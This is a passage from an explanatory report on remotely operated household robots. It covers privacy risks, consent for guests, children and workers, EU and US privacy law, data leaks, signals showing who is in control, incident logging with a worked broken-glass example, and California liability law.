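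In the second experiment, 30 people drove a robot around an apartment to list the cleaning supplies there. For half of them, the researchers had hidden the signs that children visited. They removed the toys and pushchair, hung a black sheet over the bedroom doorway and blurred the family photographs.

| Average result | Signs of children visible | Signs hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning supplies found, out of 6 | 5.13 | 5.33 |
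| Agreement that children regularly visit, from 1 to 5 | 3.86 | 2.13 |

The filters improved privacy with no measurable loss in task performance. But hiding a child's presence also removes a warning that an operator needs when moving the robot's arms. The filters were also free of errors because people had made them by hand.

Software that blurs faces can expose someone by missing a single frame. Suppose the blur fails in 1 percent of frames and a person is in view for 10 seconds at 30 frames a second. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one clear picture is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Real failures tend to come in runs, so the chance would be lower, but each run would show the face for longer. *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* notes that existing methods cannot guarantee that they conceal every sensitive object, and proposes a new method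 for live video. A filter over the whole picture, like the obscured view, avoids the problem because it does not have to find the face.

*Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (2026) found that people's preferred image resolution also varied with how close the robot was to private objects. A fixed resolution would therefore be wrong for part of each visit, especially for wrist cameras.

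A robot can still put privacy at risk if it sends a company's servers simplified data, such as maps, instead of video. In the simulated homes used in *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (Xu and Ayday, 2026), three kinds of map worked equally well for navigation. But an attacker trying to match a slightly altered map to the right home succeeded 53 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the kind of map.

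More abstract maps were not always safer, and two of the three map types swapped places in the safety ranking depending on which set of simulated houses was used. Other changes worked well. When the robot sent an object's region instead of its name, the attacker could rarely tell what the object was, and the robot still reached it 99.5 percent of the time. The matching test used altered copies of the same map, so it does not show that someone could recognise a home from a map made on a later visit.

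### People who did not sign up

Customers can consent without realizing how much they would mind what an operator sees. In surveys by Butler and colleagues, people who saw pictures of a credit card or a messy room worried more about an operator seeing these things than people who had only read their names. A provider could show customers sample footage from a similar home before they agree. Children, guests, partners and domestic workers usually get no choice, because somebody else makes the booking.

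In *It's like a pet... but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people from 15 American households to design privacy features for a shared robot. About half the households wanted to restrict what guests could do with it. Several proposed a guest mode, in which the robot would stay inactive or work within set limits during visits. Some participants were uncomfortable with the robot collecting data on guests without explicit permission, and suggested unplugging it or asking the guests first.

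These ideas have drawbacks. A robot that switches on guest mode automatically has to tell residents from visitors, which may mean recognising faces or voices. A button avoids this, but somebody has to remember to press it. Participants also noticed that a robot parked just outside an excluded room could still record what happened inside. One complained that planning around the robot's schedule would feel like being "held hostage" at home. The study took place in a laboratory made to look like a living room, and the households were mostly white and well educated, so it gives little guidance on what a cleaner or nanny would want.

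Children cannot weigh up a training licence that never expires. *Is it always watching?* (2025), an interview study of social robots, found that most participants had few worries about buying one for themselves but significant worries about buying one for a child. One parent objected to a robot recording the children's natural behaviour. A child who grows up with a robot working in the home every week may appear in hundreds of hours of video before being old enough to object. A cautious provider would leave footage of children out of training by default.

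Partners may need protection from each other. Someone who moves out but keeps access to a NEO account could use the owner's remote-control feature to watch a former partner. Participants in Li and colleagues' study suggested separate profiles and an alert whenever another user opens the camera. The robot should also show everyone in the room that someone has connected, and any adult living in the home should be able to block remote access.

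A nanny or carer might spend a whole shift on camera, and refusing could mean losing the job. Ending a Tau visit early could also cost the employer the fee. A household could at least tell workers about a visit in advance and book the robot for hours when the workers are not there.

A guest who wants footage deleted may have trouble getting Tau to delete it. The company promises not to run faces through recognition software, which is good for privacy but means it cannot search its archive for one person. The guest would have to supply the address and time of the visit.

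### Privacy law in Europe and the United States

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers video of anyone who could be identified, even if the company doesn't know the person's name. It exempts families who use a camera purely at home, but not the company that processes their footage. A company that offers robots to people in the EU needs a legal basis for each use of the video.

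A contract can justify the data processing needed to provide a service, but only for the person who signed it, so it doesn't cover guests. For other uses, the company might rely on its *legitimate interests*, which it has to weigh against the interests of the people in the video, especially children. The robot-vacuum maker iRobot, for example, cites legitimate interests in its *Privacy policy* as its basis for using customers' data to develop new products, a purpose close to training a robot. People can object to processing that relies on legitimate interests.

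The remaining option is consent, which has to be informed, freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. If a company refuses to clean for customers who don't consent to training, as Tau does in San Francisco, it would struggle to show that their consent was freely given. European regulators also doubt that workers can freely consent to monitoring by their employer.

Whatever the legal basis, the company has to tell people about the processing, collect no more data than it needs, and, in many cases, delete data on request. It must also assess high-risk uses in writing before they begin. If a contractor outside Europe watches the feed, the rules on international transfers also apply. The *Privacy policy* of Ecovacs, another vacuum maker, has separate sections on transfers and on children.

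In the United States, privacy rights vary by state. California's Consumer Privacy Act gives California residents, including those who are guests in a home, the right to find out what a business has collected about them and to have data they provided deleted. But the act covers only businesses that meet at least one of three conditions: having more than about $26.6 million in annual revenue; buying, selling or sharing the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households; or earning at least half their revenue from selling or sharing data. It may not cover a startup with eight robots.

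A 2024 amendment to the California act clarified that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it. The change matters more for a chatbot that can output a phone number than for a robot control policy that outputs arm movements. The amendment does not clearly require a robot company to remove data from one visit from a trained policy.

Illinois has a stricter law on biometric data. A company must give written notice and get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry, and the law protects guests as well as customers. Ordinary photographs do not count as such scans, so a company that keeps Tau's promise not to build face templates should largely avoid the law. The law would probably apply to a robot that recognises faces to activate guest mode.

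California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anybody records it. Keeping the robot's microphones off avoids the need for consent, but NEO takes spoken requests, so 1X has to make sure the robot does not store conversations that people reasonably expect to be private.

### The comparison with human cleaners

BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that defenders of these services argue people already give up privacy when they let in a housekeeper, electrician or plumber. The comparison has some force, since a cleaner may have a key and work alone, while Tau's operator works at the company's premises during a visit when an adult is home. The operator also cannot pocket a ring, and the company can check what the robot did.

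People usually distinguish household robots from cleaners by pointing out that robots record video. A cleaner who sees a pregnancy test on the bathroom shelf may remember it or tell a friend, but cannot replay, search or accidentally publish what they saw. If a robot records the shelf, engineers and contractors who have never met the family can look at it years later. People also behave differently when they can see who is in the room, but they cannot see a remote operator, who may be a different person from one visit to the next.

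MicroAGI runs a service, Shift, whose human cleaners clean New York apartments for free while recording footage the company can use to train robots. In BBC's *Why an AI company cleaned my New York City apartment for free*, Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, criticised the growth of such "data-bribing". MicroAGI says that software on the cameras blurs faces and other personal details before anyone uses the footage, according to Developments Today's *A domestic-data grab dressed up as a free service*. If the blurring works as described, Shift customers get more privacy protection than customers of Tau's robot.

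The comparison with cleaners therefore supports remote operation much better than it supports recording. A provider could let a vetted operator watch live and store data only if the customer chose to contribute it, perhaps in exchange for a lower price. Tau has said that it can offer cleaning at its current price because it records, so cleaning without recording would presumably cost more.

### Leaks and break-ins

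In the best-known leak from household robots, images from test versions of iRobot's vacuums reached contractors in 2020 who labelled them for AI training, and at least 15 sensitive images ended up in private Facebook groups without any hacking. The images showed a woman on the toilet and young children, according to Reviewed's *Is my robot vac spying on me?*, which drew on a December 2022 MIT Technology Review investigation. iRobot said its agreement with the testers covered sharing data with contractors, but some testers felt they had not agreed to it. Tau's view-only rule for its labelling contractor reduces this risk but cannot remove it, because someone viewing the images could still photograph the screen.

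Ecovacs' policy allowed the company to keep and use photos, videos and voice recordings that owners had deleted in the app, according to Schneier's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI*. A provider should tell customers whether a delete button removes every copy or only the one they can see.

In several cases in 2026, outsiders gained access to whole fleets. Early in the year, a Fortune headline reported that a man had accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that in October a researcher found he could access 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active companion robots made by Energize Lab, which could also be taken over remotely. In each case, a single weakness exposed many homes at once, whereas a dishonest cleaner can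 betray only the households they clean for.

Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) described a security flaw that let a person nearby take full control of some versions of Unitree's G1 humanoid, and another that let Shark vacuums command each other. Not all of the flaws it covers have fixes, but it judged the practical risk to most British households to be small. Tau also uses Unitree hardware, although that does not mean its robots share the G1's flaw.

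An intruder who takes over a humanoid controls its arms as well as its cameras, and could open a drawer to see what is inside. A service with remote operators cannot disconnect its robots from the internet, so it has to limit what an intruder can do. The robot itself should check that somebody in the home has approved a remote session. If the company's servers do the checking, whoever breaks into them can approve every session. A physical camera cover works even if all the software fails. Børnich acknowledged to The Jerusalem Post that NEO carries some risk of a security breach despite several layers of protection.

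Storing footage adds another risk, because every recording kept can be stolen. The police may also be able to get the footage with a warrant, as a Reddit user quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* pointed out. If a robot records an hour a week and the footage is stored indefinitely, a break-in after three years exposes 156 hours from each camera. A 30-day limit reduces that to four or five hours.

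### Telling people who is steering

A robot looks the same whoever controls it, so people nearby need to be told whether a person is steering it. They also need to know whether anyone is watching, because somebody can watch without steering. 1X says that its experts can remotely supervise NEO at scheduled times, so a person may be looking through the cameras while the policy moves the arms. The robot may also be recording when no person is connected. A single light that comes on only when a person takes control would not show that someone is watching or that the robot is recording.

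A clearer signal would show separately whether the robot is recording, whether a person is watching and whether that person is steering. Tesla's driverless taxis have a simpler signal, a green indicator on the rear screen that shows the cabin camera is active, according to Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*. NEO's ear rings could serve a similar purpose, but only for people who know what the lights mean. A spoken message such as "a person is now watching" would be easier for a guest to understand than a change of colour, and would also inform someone who cannot see the light.

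People also have to believe the signal. About half of the households in Li and colleagues' study wanted the robot to show physically that it was not watching, for example by turning its camera away or tilting it at the ceiling. Almost all wanted physical controls, such as a lens cover or an off button. Several compared the robot to smart speakers, which they did not trust to stop listening until someone unplugged them. An indicator light is more credible if the switch that gives the operator control also turns on the light, so that nobody can steer the robot with the light off.

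Very short sessions need more than a light, because nobody will see it if Weave's operator connects for five seconds while the family is in another room. The app could list each session afterwards with its time, length and reason. Visitors need to know about the robot before they come in. *Privacy in the age of robotics*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends clear notices at the entrances to areas where robots operate. For a home, a message from the host would be enough.

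Notifying people that they are being recorded is not the same as getting their consent. iRobot put labels on its test vacuums to show that video recording was in progress, but some testers still felt misled because the labels did not disclose that strangers would look at the pictures.

Companies' advertising shapes what people expect long before a robot arrives. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers on 28 October 2026. Three, all from Figure, were labelled as autonomous, and one from AgiBot was partly labelled. Five, from Unitree, Boston Dynamics and UBTECH, had no such label. The tenth, from 1X, had no captions to check. None of the other nine indicated when a person was steering.

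Companies have been more open about human control in live tests and service terms. When The Wall Street Journal filmed NEO in October 2025, a voice explained, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building." Tau's terms state that a person controls the robot. Børnich said that every action captioned as AI in 1X's launch video was fully autonomous, but this helps only viewers who know that the uncaptioned scenes may not be. Unitree has labeled some of its posts "Fully Autonomous" but not the launch of its newest humanoid, which drew more than 14 million views on X. The label may be missing because a person was steering the robot, or only because nobody added it.

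## Recording who was in control and reconstructing an incident

An indicator light shows who is controlling the robot now, but it keeps no record. If a robot drops a glass and a child gets hurt, the family will want to know whether the policy, the operator or the network was at fault. They can find out only if the robot kept a good control log.

### What to record

| Field | Question it answers |
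|---|---|
| Control authority and the time of every handoff | Who could move the robot at this moment? |
| Operator's commands, with the times of sending and arrival | What did the operator try to do, and when? |
| Policy's commands | What did the policy try to do? |
| Command executed, with any blending weight or safety-filter change | What did the software tell the motors to do? |
| Policy version and current instruction | Which software was running, and what was its task? |
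| Alerts and acknowledgements | When did the robot ask for help, and when did someone respond? |
| Network delay in each direction | How old was the operator's picture, and how late were the commands? |
| Video, joint positions and forces | What happened in the room, and did the robot move as commanded? |
| Household stops | Did anyone try to stop the robot, and did it stop? |

Tau's robots record the operator's commands, joint positions, forces and balance, according to Pebblebed's *Tau Robotics*, a profile by one of the company's investors. The profile does not mention recording the AI's commands or the network delay. Since the AI helps with balance, the operator's commands alone could not explain every stumble.

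### The broken glass

In this invented incident, a robot carries a glass of water across a kitchen while a four-year-old walks beside it. The provider's rules require an alert within 0.2 seconds of a slip, and messages normally take 0.2 seconds in each direction. All times are in seconds on the robot's clock.

| Time | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | The policy has control and lowers its grip command from 8 newtons to 5 |
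| 0.4 | Finger sensors detect the glass slipping |
| 1.9 | The robot raises an alert and stops walking |
| 2.1 | The alert reaches the operator's console |
| 3.0 | The operator accepts |
| 3.2 | The acceptance reaches the robot, which gives the operator control and keeps the grip at 5 newtons |
| 3.6 | The operator sends a command to tighten the grip |
| 4.2 | The glass leaves the robot's fingers |
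| 4.4 | The operator's command arrives |
| 4.6 | The glass breaks on the floor and a piece cuts the child's leg |
| 6.0 | A parent presses the stop control and the robot enters a safe hold |

The full log shows that the operator had control when the glass fell but appears not to have been responsible. The policy caused the slip by loosening its grip, and the alert came 1.3 seconds later than the rules allow. The operator accepted control within a second of seeing the alert and then sent the right command, but the command took 0.8 seconds to arrive instead of 0.2. A log that recorded only who had control would have made the operator look responsible.

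With a normal connection, the command would have arrived at 3.8 seconds, 0.4 seconds before the glass fell. With a prompt alert and the same slow connection, it would have arrived at 3.1 seconds. Either change might have saved the glass. A grip controller on the robot, like the one that protected the plastic cup, could have tightened the fingers at 0.4 seconds without waiting for a person.

Different entries would lead to different findings:

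- If the grip command had stayed at 8 newtons while the measured force fell, the likely cause would be a fault in the hand, not the policy.
- If the alert had arrived on time and the operator had taken five seconds to accept, investigators would look at the operator's attention and at how many other robots were waiting.
- If the operator's first command had opened the hand, the cause would be an operator error or a mismatch between the controls and the robot's grip at takeover.

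Missing fields can make the same incident look quite different.

| Missing field | What investigators might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| Policy's grip command | The glass was too wet to hold |
| Slip readings | The alert was prompt |
| Time the operator sent the command | The operator took 1.2 seconds to act after gaining control |
| Alert's arrival and acknowledgement | The operator ignored the alert for 2.5 seconds |
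| Policy version | The latest update caused the accident, or had already fixed the fault |

A clock error can be just as misleading. If the console's clock were 0.6 seconds ahead of the robot's, the console would record sending the command at 4.2 seconds instead of 3.6. It would then look as if the network had worked normally and the operator had waited a full second after gaining control.

Investigators can detect the clock error by comparing messages in both directions. The robot sent the alert at 1.9 seconds and the console recorded its arrival at 2.7, an apparent delay of 0.8 seconds. The console recorded sending the acceptance at 3.6 seconds, but the robot recorded its arrival at 3.2, an impossible delay of −0.4 seconds. If d is the true delay and c is how far the console's clock is ahead of the robot's, then d + c = 0.8 and d − c = −0.4, so d = 0.2 seconds and c = 0.6 seconds. This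 calculation assumes equal delays in both directions, so keeping the clocks synchronised throughout the session is better.

### Replaying a blended movement

Only one side at a time controlled the glass, but when software blends two commands, investigators also need to work out how much each one mattered. They can replay the movement in simulation with one side's command removed. If the harm no longer happens, that command was one of its causes. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) recommends this kind of counterfactual test as part of *why-because analysis*, which traces an accident back through a chain of causes.

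In the earlier vase example, the policy steered 10 cm to the left of the vase's centre, the operator steered 10 cm to the right, and an equal blend hit the middle. If investigators replay the incident with only the policy's command, the hand passes safely on the left. With only the operator's command, it passes safely on the right. The collision needed both commands, so the test identifies both as causes, even though each side had chosen a safe route. A third replay could keep both commands but use the override rule, which gives the operator full control. The hand would again miss the vase, which suggests that the real problem was the provider's choice of blending rule.

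The result depends on what "removed" means. If investigators set the operator's command to zero but still give the policy only half the weight, the hand ends up 5 cm to the left of the vase's centre and still hits it, because it needs 7 cm of clearance. If they remove the policy's command in the same way, the hand ends up 5 cm to the right and also hits the vase. Investigators using this test would then clear both the operator and the policy.

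Suppose the operator and the policy had each steered the robot straight at the vase. If a command counts as a cause only when the harm would not have happened without it, neither command counts, because either alone would have been enough. Legal theorists have proposed asking whether a command was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to cause the harm. The operator's command and the position of the vase would have been enough without the policy's command, and the position alone would not, so the operator's command counts as a cause. The same reasoning applies to the policy's command.

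Winfield and colleagues work through an invented case with a similar structure. An elderly woman called Rose falls at home, and her assistance robot fails to raise the alarm. Repeated cleaning with disinfectant had damaged its sensors, but a failed wireless link would have blocked the alarm even if the sensors had worked. Under a strict counterfactual test, the disinfectant would not count as a cause. The investigators still recommend both a backup connection and a change in cleaning, because they need a complete list of causes to prevent another accident and do not have to divide the blame.

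Longer replays are less reliable. Once the simulated hand takes a different path, the camera images change and the policy responds differently, so investigators need the exact policy version and an accurate model of the room. Many policies also choose movements partly at random, so investigators may only be able to report a probability, for example that the vase breaks in 30 of 100 replays without the operator's command. An operator working without the policy's help might also have steered differently from the start.

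### The ethical black box

Researchers have proposed a robot version of the aircraft flight recorder, called an ethical black box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) noted that researchers still had to determine what it should record, how often, over what period and with what privacy protection.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) answers some of these questions with a draft standard for a robot data recorder. The recorder receives data from the robot but sends nothing back, so it cannot interfere with the robot's work. Each entry includes both the recorder's time and the robot's time, in case their clocks differ. The standard has fields for each motor's commanded and actual position, camera images, Wi-Fi strength, and the robot's decisions and the reasons for them, but all of these are optional. It has no dedicated field for who or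 what is in control, or for a remote operator's movements, so a provider of household robots would have to define its own.

In February 2024, volunteers in Bristol staged an accident to test a black box on an exoskeleton, a powered frame that supports the wearer's arms. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes how two investigators interviewed the participants, examined the data from the black box and concluded that they had two accidents to explain.

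In the first case, a co-worker fell during a scuffle and accused the wearer of using the machine's strength to push him. The data showed no arm movement, but a fault had stopped the recorder from capturing the wearer's muscle signals, so the investigators could not be confident that the wearer was innocent. In the second case, a box fell on the wearer. Every reading dropped to zero at that moment, which clearly showed a loss of power.

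The missing muscle signals were the human's input to the machine, much like a remote operator's commands. The recorder also took readings only once a second, which would be too slow for a household robot. A glass takes about 0.43 seconds to fall 90 cm, so the whole fall could happen between two readings.

### Recorders and crash reports for vehicles

Vehicle rules are further along. An ordinary car's event recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds of data, compared with 17 to 25 hours for an aircraft's, according to Winfield and colleagues. Thirty seconds would cover the glass breaking, but not a bad grip if the robot had picked up the glass several minutes earlier. International rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, set minimum requirements for what car recorders collect and how well they survive a crash, but leave the tools for retrieving the data to national or regional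 law.

Automated vehicles also need a record of who was driving. Doherty (2021), in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, wrote that a UN working group aimed to find the cause of any crash and the status of both the automated system and the driver. The *DSSAD guidance document* from UNECE, the UN commission that writes vehicle rules, calls for time-stamped records of when automation switches on or off or resorts to a fallback, and for continuous motion and sensor data around the time of a collision.

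UN rules from June 2026 require such a recorder, along with continuous monitoring and reporting of how the vehicles perform, according to UN News (2026). It is too early to know how well the rules work. Suppliers worry about the cost of storing more data than necessary, according to CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026).

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies it names to report certain crashes under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Companies must report the most severe crashes within five days and others monthly. A crash can count if automation was in use at any time within 30 seconds of it, so handing control to a person just before impact does not exempt a company from reporting. A similar rule for household robots would cover the broken glass, because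 the policy gave up control only a second before the glass fell.

NHTSA warns that the reports are a poor basis for comparing companies. A company with better recorders may report more crashes because it learns of more. Companies do not have to say how many vehicles they operate or how far the vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep their description of a crash confidential. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised a new version of the order for dropping some reports and doing little about underreporting.

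Investigators can learn more from a detailed record of one incident. For the Austin school bus case, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records the car's question to the remote agent separately from the agent's wrong answer. The school bus also had external cameras, so Waymo was not the only possible source of video. However, the preliminary account doesn't give the time of the question or the answer, so readers can't tell from it whether a delayed image misled the agent.

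### What the law required for household robots in 2026

None of these vehicle rules covers a household robot. NHTSA's order applies only to the companies it names, and the new UN Regulation No. 185 covers classes of motor vehicle (UNECE, 2026). California had no comprehensive rules for commercial humanoids in the summer of 2026, according to KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots*. San Mateo County told its staff to draft an ordinance requiring permits, which could at least help officials learn where companies were using the robots.

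Rules on AI incidents come closer, but they target AI developers. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what evidence to keep. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that in October 2026 a White House task force put an official in charge of designing a reporting process for AI labs and said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It is unclear whether that process will cover companies that train policies for household robots.

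General product-safety law fills part of the gap. Companies that sell consumer products in the United States must promptly tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard. This rule should cover a robot that a family buys, but it is less clear whether it covers one that a cleaning service brings in and takes away. The rule also does not require a control log, and as of early December 2026 a US provider could apparently operate household robots without keeping one.

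### Who holds the log

The provider normally holds the log, which may contain evidence of the provider's own mistakes. Winfield and colleagues warn that without a proper system for investigating accidents, a family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what went wrong. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* offers a better model, in which data from an automated vehicle must be retrievable through a publicly available standard interface and the vehicle's display must show when automation switched on and off. A household robot's app could similarly list every handoff and let an injured person's family request the full log.

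The draft standard for the ethical black box gives each record a checksum, a short code calculated from the record's contents. This reveals accidental damage, but someone who deliberately edits a record can calculate a new checksum to match.

A *hash chain* makes it harder to alter records unnoticed. It uses a cryptographic hash, a code that changes unpredictably if anyone alters the data. Each record includes the hash of the record before it, so changing one record breaks every later link. The provider could still rebuild the whole chain, so the robot should send the latest hash to the household's phone or an independent body every minute. The hash reveals nothing about the home, but it cannot prove that the original readings were correct or that the robot recorded everything it should have.

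The draft standard also has the recorder overwrite its oldest records when storage is full. A robot that kept working after an accident could overwrite the evidence, so a stop command, a hard impact or a dropped object should lock the relevant records.

Using the log to assign blame could discourage operators from reporting near misses. Winfield and colleagues explain that aviation investigators keep safety inquiries separate from claims and discipline for this reason. According to UNECE, the UN working group agreed that liability could be a use of vehicle recorders but was not their main purpose. A household provider could keep voluntary near-miss reports out of disciplinary decisions while making the control log available after an injury.

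### Keeping evidence and deleting footage

According to KTVU, Tau keeps service records for seven years. A record might note that a glass broke, but that is much weaker evidence than the video and commands from the moment it fell, and the customer can have the video deleted. That customer may not be the person who was hurt. For example, a customer who left a stair gate open might want to delete footage of a visiting child's fall.

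Other robot companies have different retention rules. Under its *Spot Privacy Notice*, Boston Dynamics deletes service logs from its four-legged robot six months after upload, unless it still needs them for support or improvements. Serve Robotics, which runs delivery robots, sets retention periods partly by how long it needs records to defend against claims, but an injured person may need them for longer.

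Injured children may need the record longest. In California, an injured adult generally has two years to sue, but for a child that period usually starts at 18. The four-year-old cut by the glass could therefore sue until age 20, nine years after a record kept for seven years would have expired.

To preserve evidence without keeping all its footage, a provider could delete ordinary video after 30 days but lock the video of any chore that involved an injury, a stop or a complaint. Neither the customer nor the provider alone should be able to delete locked video, and the provider should not train on it without separate permission. European privacy law lets a company refuse to delete data it needs for legal claims, so such a lock can coexist with a right to deletion.

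The rest of the log takes up less storage than video and reveals less about the home. If it contained 200 four-byte numbers recorded 100 times a second, it would take up 288 megabytes an hour, while three cameras recording at two megabits a second each would produce 2.7 gigabytes. The hash chain can store each video's hash instead of the video. The provider could then delete the video without breaking the chain, and the log would still show that a recording had existed and who had deleted it.

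## Deciding who is legally liable for harm

A complete control log can show why the glass broke, but a court still has to decide who pays for the child's injury. Suppose the accident happened in California, the provider sold the family the robot and employed the operator, and a parent sues on the child's behalf. The court would consider what caused the harm, whether the operator or the provider was careless, whether the robot was defective, whether the household was partly at fault, and whether a contract limits the claim. State law governs most of this in the United States, so a court in another state could reach a different result.

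### What caused the harm

In California, a legal cause must be a *substantial factor* in the harm, which means more than a remote or trivial one, and an accident can have several. A court could count the policy's loosening of the robot's grip, the late alert, and the network delay in the operator's command. The takeover probably would not count, because the glass was already slipping and nothing the operator did made it worse.

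The injured person only has to show that something more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a robot hits a vase while blending two commands, and the vase breaks in every replay that includes the operator's command. If it also breaks in 30 of 100 replays without that command, the command made the difference about 70 percent of the time, which is enough. If it breaks in 60 of 100, the command made the difference only about 40 percent of the time, and the claim against the operator could fail even though the command raised the risk.

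### Whether the operator or the provider was negligent

A person commits *negligence* when they owe someone a duty of care and harm them by failing to take reasonable care. A court would compare the operator with a reasonably careful operator who had the same picture and the same network delay. This operator accepted control within a second and sent the right command, so a court is unlikely to find negligence. It would be much more likely to do so if the operator had taken five seconds to respond because they were looking at a phone.

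The provider can be negligent even if the operator was not. A well-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Juries seldom do this calculation, but they do weigh the same factors. Suppose a grip controller that works without the operator would cost $20 a year per robot and prevent one $30,000 injury per 1,000 robots each year. B is $20 and PL is 0.001 × $30,000 = $30, so leaving it out looks negligent.

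If the log is missing, the child might still have a case. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know who had hurt him. California's highest court allowed him to call on all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain their conduct. A four-year-old who cannot tell whether a person or a policy was moving the robot is in a similar position, but a court might not extend the case to robots.

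### When the provider answers for the operator

An employer has to pay for harm its employees carelessly cause while doing their jobs. Tau and 1X reportedly employ their operators, so those companies would normally be liable for an operator's mistake. The operator can be liable too, but California generally requires employers to cover losses employees incur through their work.

This makes the exact moment of a handoff less important than it may seem. If Tau also runs the AI that helps its operators, it could be liable for a mistake by either the operator or the AI. Who had control would mainly affect which kind of claim the family brings. The timing matters more when separate companies supply the operator, the policy and the robot, because each can blame the others.

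A company is generally not liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor, so a provider might prefer to hire operators as contractors. But courts look at how people work as well as what their contract calls them. If a provider chooses the console, writes the takeover procedure, assigns the robots and times every response, it has a lot of control over the work, and a court could well treat the operator as an employee. Either way, the provider would remain liable for its own carelessness, such as letting an untested operator steer a robot around children.

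If the operator works in the Philippines, the family can still sue the provider in California, where the injury happened, and California law would normally apply. Suing the operator would be less useful, since collecting a judgment abroad is slow and the operator may have little money. It may be hard to make the operator testify, in which case the log would be the main evidence of what they saw. If a foreign staffing firm pays the operator while the provider directs the work, both may count as employers.

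An operator who was serving several robots has a better defence, because nobody can steer two at once, and the claim against the provider is stronger. In the queue described earlier, with one operator and 54 robots, two-thirds of requests waited more than half a minute. A provider that knew this and still let its robots carry glasses near children would struggle to argue that an accident caused by a late response was unforeseeable.

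### Whether the robot was defective

Under *strict product liability*, a company that sells a defective product has to pay for the injuries it causes, however careful the company was. California's highest court adopted this rule in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a power tool threw a piece of wood at a man's head. A product can be defective in three ways:

- A manufacturing defect makes one item different from what its maker intended, such as a finger sensor with a loose wire.
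- A design defect affects every item. A policy that loosens its grip on wet glasses would probably count, since every robot with that version does the same.
- A warning defect is missing or inadequate information about a danger, such as failing to tell families to keep children away while the robot carries glass.

The late alert could come from a manufacturing defect or a design defect. It is a manufacturing defect if the provider's other robots raise their alerts on time, and a design defect if all of them are late.

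California has two tests for a defective design, which its highest court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This rule helps a family with no access to the policy's training data. The first test may be harder to apply, because few people have settled expectations of a household robot yet.

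### A product, a service or both

Strict liability covers products but generally not services, and a robot with a remote operator combines the two. 1X's NEO is a product when a family buys it, but the scheduled remote help that the company calls Expert Mode looks more like a service. The family has a product claim if NEO's hand breaks, and a negligence claim if the expert carelessly steers the robot into a lamp. If the expert makes a mistake because the software never aligned the headset with the robot's hand, it looks like operator error but may come from a defective design.

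The rule also covers rented robots. NEO's monthly plan resembles a lease, and California has treated companies that lease out products much like sellers since *Price v. Shell Oil* (1970).

Tau's customers never acquire the robot. The Gadgeteer describes the service as an appointment for which Tau staff bring the robot to the home. In *Ferrari v. Grand Canyon Dories* (1995), a California appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a rafting company because its customers had paid for a trip rather than a raft. The same reasoning could protect Tau, whose customers pay for a clean floor. But in *Newmark v. Gimbel's* (1969), New Jersey's highest court held a beauty salon strictly liable for a hair treatment that injured a customer, even though the salon was providing a service. Whether strict liability applies to a cleaning robot is therefore open to argument.

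| What failed | A robot the family bought | A robot a cleaning service brought |
|---|---|---|
| Hand or sensor | Product claim against the seller and the maker of the part | Product claim against the makers; probably a negligence claim against the service |
| Learned policy | Product claim, if the court treats the software as part of the robot | Probably a negligence claim against the service; possibly a product claim against an outside supplier |
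| Operator | Negligence claim against the operator and the provider | Negligence claim against the operator and the service |

Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, partly because older cases defined products as physical things. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the design of the Character.AI chatbot app go ahead. It should be easier to argue that a control policy built into a robot is a product, because when the policy fails, a physical object causes the injury.

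### Whether the household contributed

California reduces an injured person's compensation in proportion to their share of the fault. Its courts treat children under five as incapable of negligence, so a four-year-old cannot be at fault for walking beside a robot.

The provider could still blame a parent. In California, each defendant who shares the fault may have to pay all the medical costs and other economic losses, but pays compensation for pain and suffering only in proportion to its fault. Suppose the child's medical bills are $5,000, and the jury values the pain and suffering at $20,000 and puts 80 percent of the fault on the provider and 20 percent on a parent who ignored an instruction to keep children away. The provider would owe up to $5,000 + 0.8 × $20,000 = $21,000.

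A parent's share of fault depends on what the provider could expect. A provider that sells a robot for family homes knows that children run about in kitchens. A jury might give little weight to an instruction to keep every child out of the room for an entire visit, because it would be so hard to follow.

### What the contract excludes

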